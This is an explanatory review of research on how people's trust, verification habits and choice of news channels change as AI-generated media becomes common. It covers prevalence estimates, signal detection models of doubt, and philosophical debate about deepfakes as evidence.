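# How audiences change their trust, checking habits and choice of channels when synthetic media is abundant

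## Why the audience's response matters, and how much synthetic media people meet

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. They have become cheap and fast to make since 2022, when text and image generators reached the general public, and people online know they exist. Researchers in communication, psychology and computer science study how people react to that knowledge. People might judge what they see more accurately, doubt everything, or move to sources they trust. Their reaction affects how much harm AI-made fakes will do, because a fake does most of its harm through the people who believe it.

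One video shows the problem. In June 2025 Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, traced a clip of what looked like a nuclear explosion. It came from a YouTube channel that specialises in AI-made explosions, and its creator had labelled it as AI. Someone then reposted it on TikTok, without the label, as real footage from Iran. Imagine two people who come across the TikTok copy. A trusting viewer reasons as most people would have in 2015: shaky phone footage of an explosion means that something exploded. A wary viewer knows that anyone can now make such a clip, looks for a news agency reporting a nuclear blast in Iran, and finds none. The clip is the same for both, and it misleads only one of them. Such clips can last, too. The subject of Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) is an AI clip that had been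 circulating since 2025 when people began passing it off as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. (Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity.)

The trusting viewer belongs to a *naive audience*, one that judges content as people did before fakes were common. The wary viewer practised *verification*, which means checking an item against something outside it, such as its source, another outlet or a call back to the person it shows. If the wary viewer goes on to doubt anonymous explosion clips but still believes footage from a news agency with a good record, that is *recalibration*, a change in trust that follows the real reliability of a source or type of content. If the same person decides that no footage from Iran is worth believing, that is *blanket distrust*, a fall in belief in both fakes and *authentic content*, which is a recording or text that is what it is presented as. The person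 might instead give up on TikTok for war news and read a newspaper. That is a *channel choice*, a decision about which outlets, platforms and contacts to use, avoid or abandon.

A synthetic item is a fake only when it is presented as something it is not. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels that credit AI use in social media feeds, told participants to count posts that AI had made entirely and also posts in which AI had added, replaced or removed a part. By that definition, a holiday photo from which AI has erased a stranger is partly AI-generated, but few people would call it a fake.

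### Why a forecast depends on its audience

People who forecast misuse start from a *threat model*, an account of who could cause harm, by what steps, and how much. With fakes, one step is always that somebody believes them. Suppose a false video reaches a million people, 30% believe it, and one believer in a hundred does something harmful as a result. That makes 3,000 harmful acts. If only 10% believe it, the same video leads to 1,000. A forecaster who takes the 30% from an experiment on people who had never thought about deepfakes, and multiplies it by the far larger number of fakes now in circulation, will probably overestimate this kind of harm.

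Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone now verifies who they are talking to. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024. An employee joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, which the fraudsters had assembled from publicly available video and voice recordings. Once the employee had accepted the meeting as authentic, the fraudsters gave ordinary instructions and approvals for large transfers. They didn't have to defeat the firm's controls, because in practice the check was whether the faces and voices seemed right. Calling a colleague on a known number would probably have ended the fraud.

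Ferrara worries more about the harm that wariness itself may do. When fakes are everywhere and checking takes a lot of effort, he argues, a society can fall into credulity or cynicism, and people may rationally stop giving weight to digital evidence. A viewer who has stopped believing videos won't be fooled by the false video in the example, but will be in danger if the next one is an authentic flood warning. A forecaster who counts only the people who believe fakes would miss this harm.

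### How much synthetic media there is

How wary people should be depends on the *base rate*, the share of fakes among the items a person comes across. Nobody has measured it directly for a whole population. Researchers have instead measured the share of AI content in particular places, and the results range from under 1% to about 40%.

The best measurements are of text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Detection software flags some human prose and misses some machine prose, so the team corrected the estimate for both errors. They measured false alarms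 on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, and misses on texts of known origin.

The headline figure gives a page nobody reads the same weight as a page with a million readers, so it is a poor guide to how much AI text people meet. AI text is most common on sites that probably have the fewest readers. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other important sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which holds small firms and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes the big platforms and a few global institutions. Someone who spends the day on large sites probably meets a good deal less AI text than the headline figure suggests.

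In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower number for almost the same month. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 archive. They also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors. The gap probably comes from the correction for missed text, which Pew did not make, and from how much editing a page needed before it counted. Language cannot explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, which should have raised Pew's figure.

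Both figures include pages that are many years old, and the share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language sites from the Internet Archive month by month and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each. They classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center found a similar share, over a third, among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This agreement is weaker than it looks because, as Pew notes in its methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web.

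News has less synthetic media. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed detectable AI use, and most of those were in small local outlets. The share varies widely between online platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews earlier estimates of roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora, and 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. AI images still made up under 0.5% of Reddit's image posts in late 2023.

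These text figures measure the use of AI, not the number of fakes. The 24% would include, for example, a roofing contractor's web page that was tidied up with a chatbot and misleads nobody.

The evidence on images and video is thinner and older. Stanusch and colleagues, working for the non-profit AI Forensics, searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags (on Trump, Zelensky, the pope, health and history, with translations) from accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently coded the top 30 results for each search, without seeing any AI labels. About a quarter of TikTok results contained AI imagery (183 of 720 on 16 June 2025 and 161 of 690 ten days later). The investigators estimated the share on Instagram at about 5%, although their country-by-country counts come to 2% or 3%. More than 80% of the AI imagery was photorealistic, and only about half of TikTok's carried any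 AI label.

The study used search results rather than feeds because a feed depends so much on what its owner has already watched. It covered topics chosen partly because AI images about them had gone viral, which probably raises the share of AI content. It left unclear cases out of the AI count, which lowers it. Much of what it found under the politicians' names was satire, such as world leaders as toddlers, which hardly anyone would mistake for real footage.

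The nearest thing to a sample of a feed comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. According to *Rapid Increase in Fake Online Content Highlights Urgent Need for AI Detection* in The Quantum Record, Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 short videos it was shown. About a third were "brainrot", Kapwing's term for attention-grabbing and mainly AI-generated clips. Because the account had no viewing history, the result doesn't show what YouTube offers regular users, and a single account can't show how much the share varies between accounts.

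### Two larger numbers

Two statements from October 2026 are easier to remember than any of these samples. In *What's the harm?* (2026), Joseph O'Leary, Full Fact's training manager, writes that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake.

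Full Fact's quarter is a share of a small and unusual set of items. In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) counts just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, all on claims that its staff thought worth checking. At that rate, a quarter is about 190 items a year. The figure gives a good idea of how British fact-checkers' work has changed, but almost none of how often people in Britain meet fakes on their phones. The same holds for *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which Full Fact wrote with the University of Westminster. The researchers assembled its 112 items to rate them for harm, and they describe the set as a snapshot.

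Farid's estimate of half refers to widely viewed content, so a clip with ten million views counts for far more than a clip with ten. This measure is closer to what people see than a count of web pages. But it is an expert's judgement, which nobody can check by recounting, as they could with Stanusch and colleagues' 720 search results. "Fake" is also broader than "AI-generated", since an old war video with a new caption is fake but involves no AI.

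All of these numbers could be true of one feed. Suppose it has 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are synthetic, nearly all of them cartoons, stock pictures and jokes. Suppose also that 100 posts make a claim a fact-checker would take up, that 24 of those are AI fakes, and that half of the 100 most-watched posts are synthetic. A random sample of the feed then gives 20%, a fact-checker reports 24%, and an expert thinking about what goes viral says half. But only 0.24% of all posts, or about one in 400, are AI fakes that make a checkable false claim. That share is probably the most useful of the four for someone deciding whether to believe the next post, and the published estimates come least close to measuring it.

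### What people believe they meet

People adapt to their own impression of how much synthetic media is around, rather than to any of these figures. There are good reasons to think that impression is inaccurate.

People can't reliably report how much synthetic media they see, because they often can't recognise it. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-generated in an online test. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures were deliberately hard, so everyday accuracy may well be better. If errors were equally common on real and AI pictures, a person with 54% accuracy whose feed was 5% synthetic would take about 46% of it for AI, mostly by mistake. If the synthetic share rose fivefold to 25%, the share they took for AI would rise only to about 48%.

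Surveys have the same problem. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, describe a tool that tests questionnaires on simulated respondents before real people see them. One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. A simulated respondent who knew a lot about AI answered "Often" because such a person would be better at spotting it, while another worried about not being able to identify it. The answers mixed up how much AI content there was with how much each respondent could recognise. The suggested fix was to ask about content that people *believed* was AI-made, which is clearer but measures only perceived exposure. *Unspectacular Feed* likewise asked about posts that viewers "knew or suspected" involved AI.

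Many people seem to know they are guessing when they judge whether a video is real. In a YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March 2026, only 3% of British adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

People's impressions of what AI content does can also differ from measurements. Dolezal and colleagues asked American adults whether they were encountering more factual errors online as AI content spread, and about three quarters leaned towards yes. Across 33 monthly samples of archived websites, the team found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. This is only suggestive, because 33 samples could miss a modest effect and the archived websites are not the ones the respondents read. The respondents who used AI least were the most convinced of its bad effects.

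An audience that knows it is watching synthetic video can still be fooled for a moment, and can also suspect that its own members are bots. On Sora, OpenAI's platform for AI-generated video, every clip was synthetic and users knew it. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) read 254 comments on 41 of these videos for *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*. Many commenters closely inspected shadows, splashes and reflections. Others admitted that they had briefly forgotten the clip was AI. Quite a few predicted that other people would be fooled, usually Facebook users or their own mothers, and some suspected that their fellow commenters were bots. The sample is small and includes only people keen enough to comment.

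People who believe the internet is full of fakes can become better at judging what they see, become more doubtful of everything, or change where they get their news, and these responses are easy to confuse. Suppose fewer people in a survey believe a certain kind of AI clip than did two years ago. Better judgement and general doubt could both explain this, but belief in authentic footage would fall only with general doubt, so researchers can separate the two only by showing people both kinds of footage. A change of source might not appear in such a survey. People who stop getting their news where fakes circulate may be fooled less often while judging any single clip as badly as ever, so researchers also have to record where people get their news.

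## How much doubt is justified when fakes become common

Researchers who show people a mix of authentic items and fakes can measure H, the share of authentic items that people accept, and F, the share of fakes that they accept. A perfect judge would have an H of 1 and an F of 0, and someone who guessed would accept both kinds equally often. Most people do better than guessing, but not by much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, found that people accepted about 80% of real everyday photographs (H = 0.80) and about 42% of AI-generated ones (F = 0.42).

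Someone who knew their own H and F still couldn't tell how far to trust a picture they had accepted. That also depends on the base rate. Call it p. Suppose p is 20% and the person sees 1,000 pictures. Of the 800 authentic ones they accept 640, and of the 200 fakes they accept 84. They have accepted 724 pictures, and 640 of those, or 88%, are authentic. The same steps work for any values. A share (1−p)H of all items is both authentic and accepted, and a share pF is both fake and accepted, so:

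chance that an accepted item is authentic = (1−p)H / [(1−p)H + pF]

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how likely something is after seeing evidence. A similar formula, p(1−F) / [p(1−F) + (1−p)(1−H)], gives the chance that a rejected item really is a fake. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.42, the results are:

| Share of fakes (p) | Accepted items that are authentic | Rejected items that are fake |
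|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3% |
| 20% | 88% | 42% |
| 50% | 66% | 74% |
| 80% | 32% | 92% |

The person in every row is equally good at judging pictures, and only the share of fakes differs. Where 1% of pictures are fakes, almost every picture this person accepts is authentic, but so are 97% of the pictures they reject. Out of 1,000 pictures, they reject 198 authentic ones and accept about four of the ten fakes, making about 202 mistakes. Someone who believed every picture would make ten.

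Much synthetic media misleads nobody, so the 1% row is probably closer to most people's feeds than the 50% row. Li and colleagues asked people whether pictures were AI-made, so their figures only approximate how well people spot fakes.

Anyone who takes "AI-made" to mean "false" will doubt some true claims and believe some false ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people news posts with pictures and varied whether an AI label appeared. The labels lowered belief in false claims paired with AI images. But they also made people more hesitant about true claims paired with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made images.

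### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

People who grow suspicious usually accept fewer fakes and fewer authentic items at the same time. Psychologists separate this from better judgement with signal detection theory, a method that grew out of work on radar operators. The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer an impression of authenticity, which is a point on a scale. Authentic items tend to score higher than fakes, but the scores of each group spread out in a bell curve and the two curves overlap. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (say "d-prime"), which measures discernment, the ability to tell authentic from fake. The viewer accepts every item that scores above some cut-off. That cut-off is the criterion, c, and it runs from zero at the midpoint between the two peaks. Both follow from H and F:

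d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.42) is −0.20. The people in the picture test therefore had a d′ of 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04 and a c of −½(0.84 − 0.20) = −0.32. A negative c means a person leans towards accepting, and a positive c towards rejecting.

Suppose that one of these people spends a year reading alarming stories about deepfakes and ends up with H = 0.50 and F = 0.15. They fall for far fewer fakes than before, but their d′ is still 1.04, because z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.15) is −1.04. Only the criterion has moved, from −0.32 to 0.52. This is blanket distrust, in which the person rejects more items, both real and fake, without getting better at telling them apart.

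Saying "no" more often might still be sensible, depending on how common fakes are. This person would make 30 more mistakes per 100 authentic items and 27 fewer per 100 fakes, so their total mistakes would fall only if fakes made up more than about 53% of what they see. In a feed with 20% fakes, their mistakes would rise from 244 to 430 per 1,000 items.

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. Let k be the harm of accepting a fake divided by the harm of rejecting an authentic item. If accepting a fake is ten times as bad, k is 10, and the same distrust is justified once p reaches 10%. In cases like the fraudulent video meeting in Hong Kong, k is far above 10, because a wrong refusal leads only to an extra phone call and a wrong approval can cost millions. For a flood warning, k is below 1, because believing a fake one wastes only an afternoon. If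 k is one tenth, distrust is justified only once about 92% of warnings are fakes.

### The best criterion

H = 0.50 and F = 0.15 was just one place to put the cut-off. The best place follows from a short argument. If the two bell curves have the same width, an authentic item is e^(d′x) times as likely as a fake to give an impression of strength x. Accepting an item risks a cost k if it is fake, and rejecting it risks a cost of 1 if it is authentic. A sensible viewer accepts when the second risk is larger, and the two risks are equal where e^(d′x) = kp/(1−p). Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

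c = ln[kp/(1−p)] / d′

For a viewer with a d′ of 1.04, it comes to:

| Share of fakes (p) | Best c if both mistakes cost the same (k = 1) | Best c if accepting a fake costs ten times as much (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.4 | −2.2 |
| 20% | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 3.5 |

A c of −4.4 amounts to believing everything, and a c of 3.5 to believing nothing. The people in the picture test, at −0.32, had about the right criterion if both kinds of mistake were equally bad and 42% of pictures were fakes. Their criterion would also be right if accepting a fake were ten times as bad as rejecting a real picture and 7% were fakes. At 1% fakes, it would be right only if accepting a fake were about 70 times as bad. So we can't tell from H and F alone whether an audience is too trusting or too wary. Anyone who claims it is either one is also assuming something about p and k, and should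 state that assumption.

Because d′ is in the formula's denominator, the best criterion becomes more extreme as discernment gets worse. If authentic pictures and fakes look nearly the same, examining a picture helps little, and the viewer should mostly go by how common fakes are and how bad a mistake would be. As image generators improve, d′ for the unaided eye will probably keep falling, and general suspicion can't make up for the loss.

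Verification can reduce a viewer's errors further than choosing the right level of doubt can. If 20% of items are fake, both kinds of error are equally bad, and d′ (how well the viewer can tell fakes from real items) is 1.04, even the best criterion for calling something fake leaves the viewer wrong about 18% of the time. If checks raised d′ to 3, the best criterion would leave them wrong about 5% of the time. This calculation leaves out the time that checks take.

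People can also do better by using a separate cut-off for each source. Suppose that half of a person's pictures come from a news agency, where one in 1,000 is fake, and half from anonymous accounts, where 40% are, so that about 20% are fake overall. A viewer who applies one cut-off to every picture is wrong at least 18% of the time. A viewer who believes everything from the agency, and applies the best cut-off for 40% fakes to the anonymous accounts, is wrong about 14% of the time, despite being no better at spotting fakes. This is the simplest form of recalibration, and a study can't detect it if the pictures are shown without their sources.

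### Where people start from

People don't use these formulas in daily life, so it matters what they do by default. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, people presume that others are honest. Levine thinks this makes sense because most communication is honest most of the time, and because presuming honesty makes communication efficient. It also lets an occasional liar go undetected. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, *When to believe lies*, he adds that people don't consciously think about whether someone is honest until something triggers the thought. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) lists some of the triggers that the theory recognises: a motive to deceive, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, and a warning from a third party.

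In signal detection terms, this default is a very low criterion, which is close to the best one when the base rate is low. But signal detection assumes that the viewer weighs every item, while in Levine's theory viewers weigh nothing until a trigger appears. If he is right, laboratory tests probably exaggerate everyday suspicion, because the question "is this picture real or AI-generated?" is itself a trigger. People scrolling through a feed would then have an H above 0.80 and an F above 0.42.

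Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, thinks people are vigilant about what they hear. He argues that they compare it with what they already believe, consider who is speaking and what that person stands to gain, and are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. Researchers still disagree about how widespread false information is and how much it affects people, which is why Undark's podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) brought Mercier together with Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist.

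If Levine is right, people will believe a fake when nothing about it raises suspicion, unless some trigger, such as constant talk about deepfakes, makes them more wary. If Mercier is right, people will usually reject a fake that contradicts their beliefs, however realistic it looks, and readily accept one that agrees with them. The main concern is then that they will also reject authentic footage of something surprising.

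Pantazi et al. accept that a bias towards belief is efficient where information is mostly accurate. But they also discuss a finding that is awkward for both accounts, which is that people tend to believe information even after someone has told them it is inaccurate. Such a third-party warning is one of Levine's triggers, so it ought to switch the default off, and a vigilant person should also use it as a cue. People's criterion may therefore be slow to follow the real base rate, even when they have been warned.

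### The case for more trust

Mercier, Alberto Acerbi and Sacha Altay argue that efforts to fight misinformation are bound to have tiny effects if there is little of it to begin with. Some research puts false information at under 1% of people's news diets. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* describes a 2022 simulation by the three researchers in which a small rise in people's acceptance of reliable news improved how well informed they were more than a cut in their acceptance of misinformation did.

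This is because the overall rate of mistakes is (1−p)(1−H) + pF. Raising H by one percentage point removes 1−p points of error, while lowering F by one point removes only p. When p is 1%, a point of H therefore prevents 99 times as many mistakes as a point of F. At that p, the people in the picture test would make about ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 items if they accepted 81% of authentic items instead of 80%, but only about four fewer if they never believed another fake.

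This is a good argument, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that the two mistakes are about equally bad. At a p of 1%, the advantage disappears once accepting a fake is 99 times as bad as rejecting an authentic item, a ratio that is absurd for celebrity gossip but modest for a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer. The second is that falsehood is still rare. The under-1% estimates come from studies published in 2019 and 2020, before the general public had image generators, and they cover news rather than everything people see. The third is that somebody can raise H without raising F. A campaign that just tells people to trust the news more would probably lower their criterion for everything. That still helps when fakes are very rare, but it stops helping as they become common, and the campaigner would need to know p to tell when.

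### Whether recordings can still settle disputes

Doubt can harm the person who doubts, but some philosophers think widespread doubt about recordings would do much wider damage. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways. They correct false testimony afterwards, as when a White House tape showed in 1974 that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. They also discourage false testimony beforehand, because people who describe a public event know that a camera may have caught it. Rini thinks the second effect matters more, and she calls the two together an epistemic backstop.

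Rini's main worry is that wary people will come to "reflexively distrust all recordings", not that people will believe deepfakes. She imagines a run of public quarrels in which someone plausibly dismisses a damaging tape as a fake and experts argue for weeks without settling it. After enough of these, a recording would be no better as evidence than the word of whoever supplied it. A painting of a temple is already like that, because the viewer has to trust that the painter didn't move the temple. Witnesses would then have less reason to be careful, since they could dismiss any inconvenient video as a deepfake. If she is right, k leaves out part of the harm of blanket distrust, because one person's doubt also makes other people less honest.

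People have known for decades that photographs can lie, yet they still rely on testimony. Rini replies that this is partly because video could be used to check the photographs. She also thinks the ease of making deepfakes matters. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm and said no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have fabricated two matching videos overnight. Deepfakes still looked crude when Rini wrote, and she was looking five or ten years ahead. AI video generators have since made that kind of quick fabrication much more feasible.

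Fallis (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's measure of information. A video is evidence that an event happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. The higher the ratio of the two probabilities, the better the evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain politician took a bribe. If they did, there is a 10% chance that a video of it turns up, and if they didn't, there is a 0.1% chance that a fake one does. The ratio is 100, and a viewer who sees the video should put the chance of a bribe at about 50%. If easily made deepfakes raise the 0.1% to 2%, the ratio drops to 5, and the viewer should put the chance at about 5%. Even an authentic video is then much weaker evidence. Fallis explains in *Seeing is not believing* that this loss matters because people have limited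 time and need some sources they can trust without much checking.

A high probability may not be enough for knowledge, either. Philosophers often discuss a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but many philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, because the driver could easily have been looking at a fake. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, asks whether people who watch authentic videos are now in the same position. Matthews points out that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard can't answer no by appealing to the rarity of sophisticated deepfakes, because he holds that knowledge rules out errors that could easily have happened, however improbable. Pritchard uses this view to explain why people with a lottery ticket don't know that it will lose, whatever the odds. *Real Fakes*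 contains a related claim, that fakes can undermine the justification for a belief even where the belief stays true. For someone deciding whether to act on a video, though, the probability and consequences of a mistake probably matter more than whether they count as knowing.

### The reply from sources and institutions

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that Rini has misdescribed what people were trusting. Drawing on the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sandy Goldberg, he holds that viewers have always relied on the practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on its rules, as well as on the camera. News photographs remain believable despite Photoshop because newsrooms treat doctoring pictures as unprofessional and punish it. In his view, deepfakes are another way of breaking rules that people already broke, so they make recordings somewhat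 less valuable as evidence without changing what kind of evidence they are. He adds that testimony may not need a different kind of evidence as a backstop, since people can also check witnesses against one another.

His evidence is historical. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert was selling pictures of Paris Commune atrocities assembled from street scenes, posed actors and pasted-on heads. In the 1880s American newspapers routinely touched up their photographs. A shift in the profession did more to change this than any detector. By the late 1890s reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral term for a technique into an insult, news photographers built their reputation on not faking, and after the 1930s manipulation became less common.

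This history is a problem for the idea that a flood of fakes must end trust in recordings for good. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because the change took roughly half a century. This is consistent with Rini's view that the transition itself would be harmful, because nobody alive has practised judging public events without recordings. Professional rules also work best on people with a profession to lose, unlike someone who anonymously reposts an AI clip as war footage.

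Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, answer Fallis with a theory from biology. Animal signals often stay reliable despite cheats. Harmless milk snakes copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes, and predators still avoid stripes. Several things help keep signals honest, including a shared interest in accurate information, physical limits on cheating, the extra resources faking takes, and punishment. Atencia-Linares and Artiga find versions of all four in photography. They agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in a video, but deny that this makes the video untrustworthy.

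Their argument about the difficulty of faking is out of date. In 2022 they could say that a convincing deepfake required a powerful graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of source footage, while a child could take an honest photograph. Anyone can now produce a realistic clip by typing a sentence. They had allowed for this, writing that viewers may come to react differently to photographs and videos if faking becomes as easy as honesty.

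Atencia-Linares and Artiga's other argument doesn't depend on the technology. A bee loses only a moment by visiting a fake flower but misses out on pollen by ignoring an authentic one, so visiting flowers can be worthwhile even when most are fakes. If the fake flowers eat bees, a few of them are enough to make visiting a bad idea. In the same way, they argue, it could be reasonable to trust videos in a world where deepfakes outnumber authentic ones, provided that most of the deepfakes are of things like funny cats. This corresponds to a small k in the formula for the best criterion. If believing a fake is a tenth as bad as rejecting an authentic video, then even with 60% fakes a viewer with a d′ of 1.04 should accept about 99% of authentic videos and 90% of the fakes. They say that whether most fakes in circulation do little harm is an empirical question, and that a single harmful one, in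 an election for example, can still do great damage. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also rejects the conclusions of Fallis and Rini, and thinks deepfakes can do major political harm only under fairly special conditions in countries with sophisticated mass media.

Fallis and Habgood-Coote disagree much less if Fallis's ratio is calculated separately for each source. In the bribery example, easily made deepfakes raised the chance of a false video from 0.1% to 2%. That increase is plausible for a clip from an unknown account, but not for footage shot by a broadcaster's own crew, who would lose their jobs over a fake. The ratio for the broadcaster may therefore still be near 100. Habgood-Coote is then right about the broadcaster, and Fallis about the unknown account.

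Recordings made by people with no standing remain in dispute. An amateur's film became the best-known record of John F. Kennedy's assassination. In 2018 a Japanese reporter's phone recording forced out a senior finance official who had denied harassing her. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that disbelieved them. Trust in institutions does not easily explain why such recordings were persuasive, since they convinced people who would not have taken the word of the person who made them. Habgood-Coote could answer that viewers were relying on a practice here too, because hardly anyone with a phone faked videos. But almost everyone with a phone can now fake a video, which hardly anyone could do then. A bystander who films something today may need footage from a second camera, or a newsroom willing to find the witnesses, before strangers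 have good reason to believe the video.

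## What meeting fakes does to belief in authentic content

Many people doubt true news even before an experimenter shows them a fake. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, in which participants rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. On average, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, so most people can tell the two apart when a researcher asks them to.

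Pfänder and Altay also measured whether people err more by doubting true news or by believing false news. On a scale from 0 (not accurate at all) to 1 (completely accurate), participants rated true headlines 0.60 on average and false ones 0.36, so they were 0.40 away from the right answer on true news and 0.36 away on false news. Weighted across all the studies, this lean towards doubt was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. Among participants whose individual answers were available, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

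The lean towards doubt depends a lot on how researchers ask. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. It also depends on politics. Participants leaned towards doubt by about 0.58 on news that didn't suit their side, but showed no clear lean on news that did.

The choice of false headlines can reverse the result. Nearly all the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites. Fact-checkers probably pick claims that already look dubious, which makes them easier to reject than an average falsehood. Three papers instead collected new headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after publication. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than participants in the other studies, and leaned towards believing headlines.

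People's own accounts of their suspicion are an even worse guide. After their picture test, Li and colleagues asked participants which answer they lean toward when they can't decide. About 70% of those who had judged everyday pictures said "AI-generated", as did 89% of a group that had judged pictures of special situations. Yet both groups accepted about 80% of the real photographs as real. The special-situations group also accepted 60% of the AI-generated pictures, which gives it a criterion of −0.54, a clear bias toward accepting pictures as real. Perhaps people are seldom undecided about a good fake, so they rarely apply their suspicious rule.

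All this makes it hard to say how doubtful people are in absolute terms. It is easier to find out whether fakes change the level of doubt, because researchers can randomly show some people more fakes than others and compare the groups.

### Feeds full of false headlines

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two online experiments with 2,735 people in the United States. Each person rated about 18 headlines, of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they didn't rate the headlines as less accurate, and they were no better or worse at telling true from false.

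The same team had drawn a different conclusion in a preprint a year earlier. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) reported that participants mistook true news for false more often than false news for true, and that seeing more false headlines made this worse. They concluded that false news does harm partly by lowering belief in true news. In signal detection terms, this is a shift in the criterion. The published version uses data from the same 2,735 people but no longer makes this claim, so the effect is probably small, if it exists at all. The experiments provide good evidence that seeing many false headlines lowers trust in the media, but only weak evidence that it makes people reject authentic reports.

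Participants who saw more false headlines also became more overconfident about their ability to spot them. That could matter outside the laboratory, because *Sure Enough to Share* (2026) reports a correlation between overconfidence in spotting AI video and intentions to share, though the overconfidence may not cause those intentions.

Reed Orchinik, then at MIT, ran a similar experiment and did find a shift in the criterion. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (2024), Orchinik gave people a news feed that was either mostly true or mostly false. The split was 80% to 20%, according to *The news we use*, a review of the headlines that psychologists use in such studies. People made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever kind of headline was rarer. After many false headlines, they were more likely to judge the next true one false. *Adaptive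 Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a replication that gave participants an incentive.

In Orchinik's modelling, the mistakes came from people's first reactions, which behaved like an estimate of how much of the feed was true. The formula for the best criterion gives much the same result, so people's growing doubt was a sensible response to the feed they saw.

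Orchinik found that intuitions formed in one environment spilled over into new ones. Someone who has spent an hour on a feed full of falsehoods may then read a reliable newspaper with the same suspicion. That suspicion would be a reasonable adjustment to the feed, but close to blanket distrust when applied to the newspaper.

These results are hard to reconcile with the published version of the headline experiments, where the share of false items didn't change how accurate people thought the headlines were. Different measures may explain part of the gap. Orchinik looked at mistakes and how fast people made them, while Altay and colleagues asked for accuracy ratings. A change in people's first reaction might show up in quick mistakes but fade by the time they settle on a rating.

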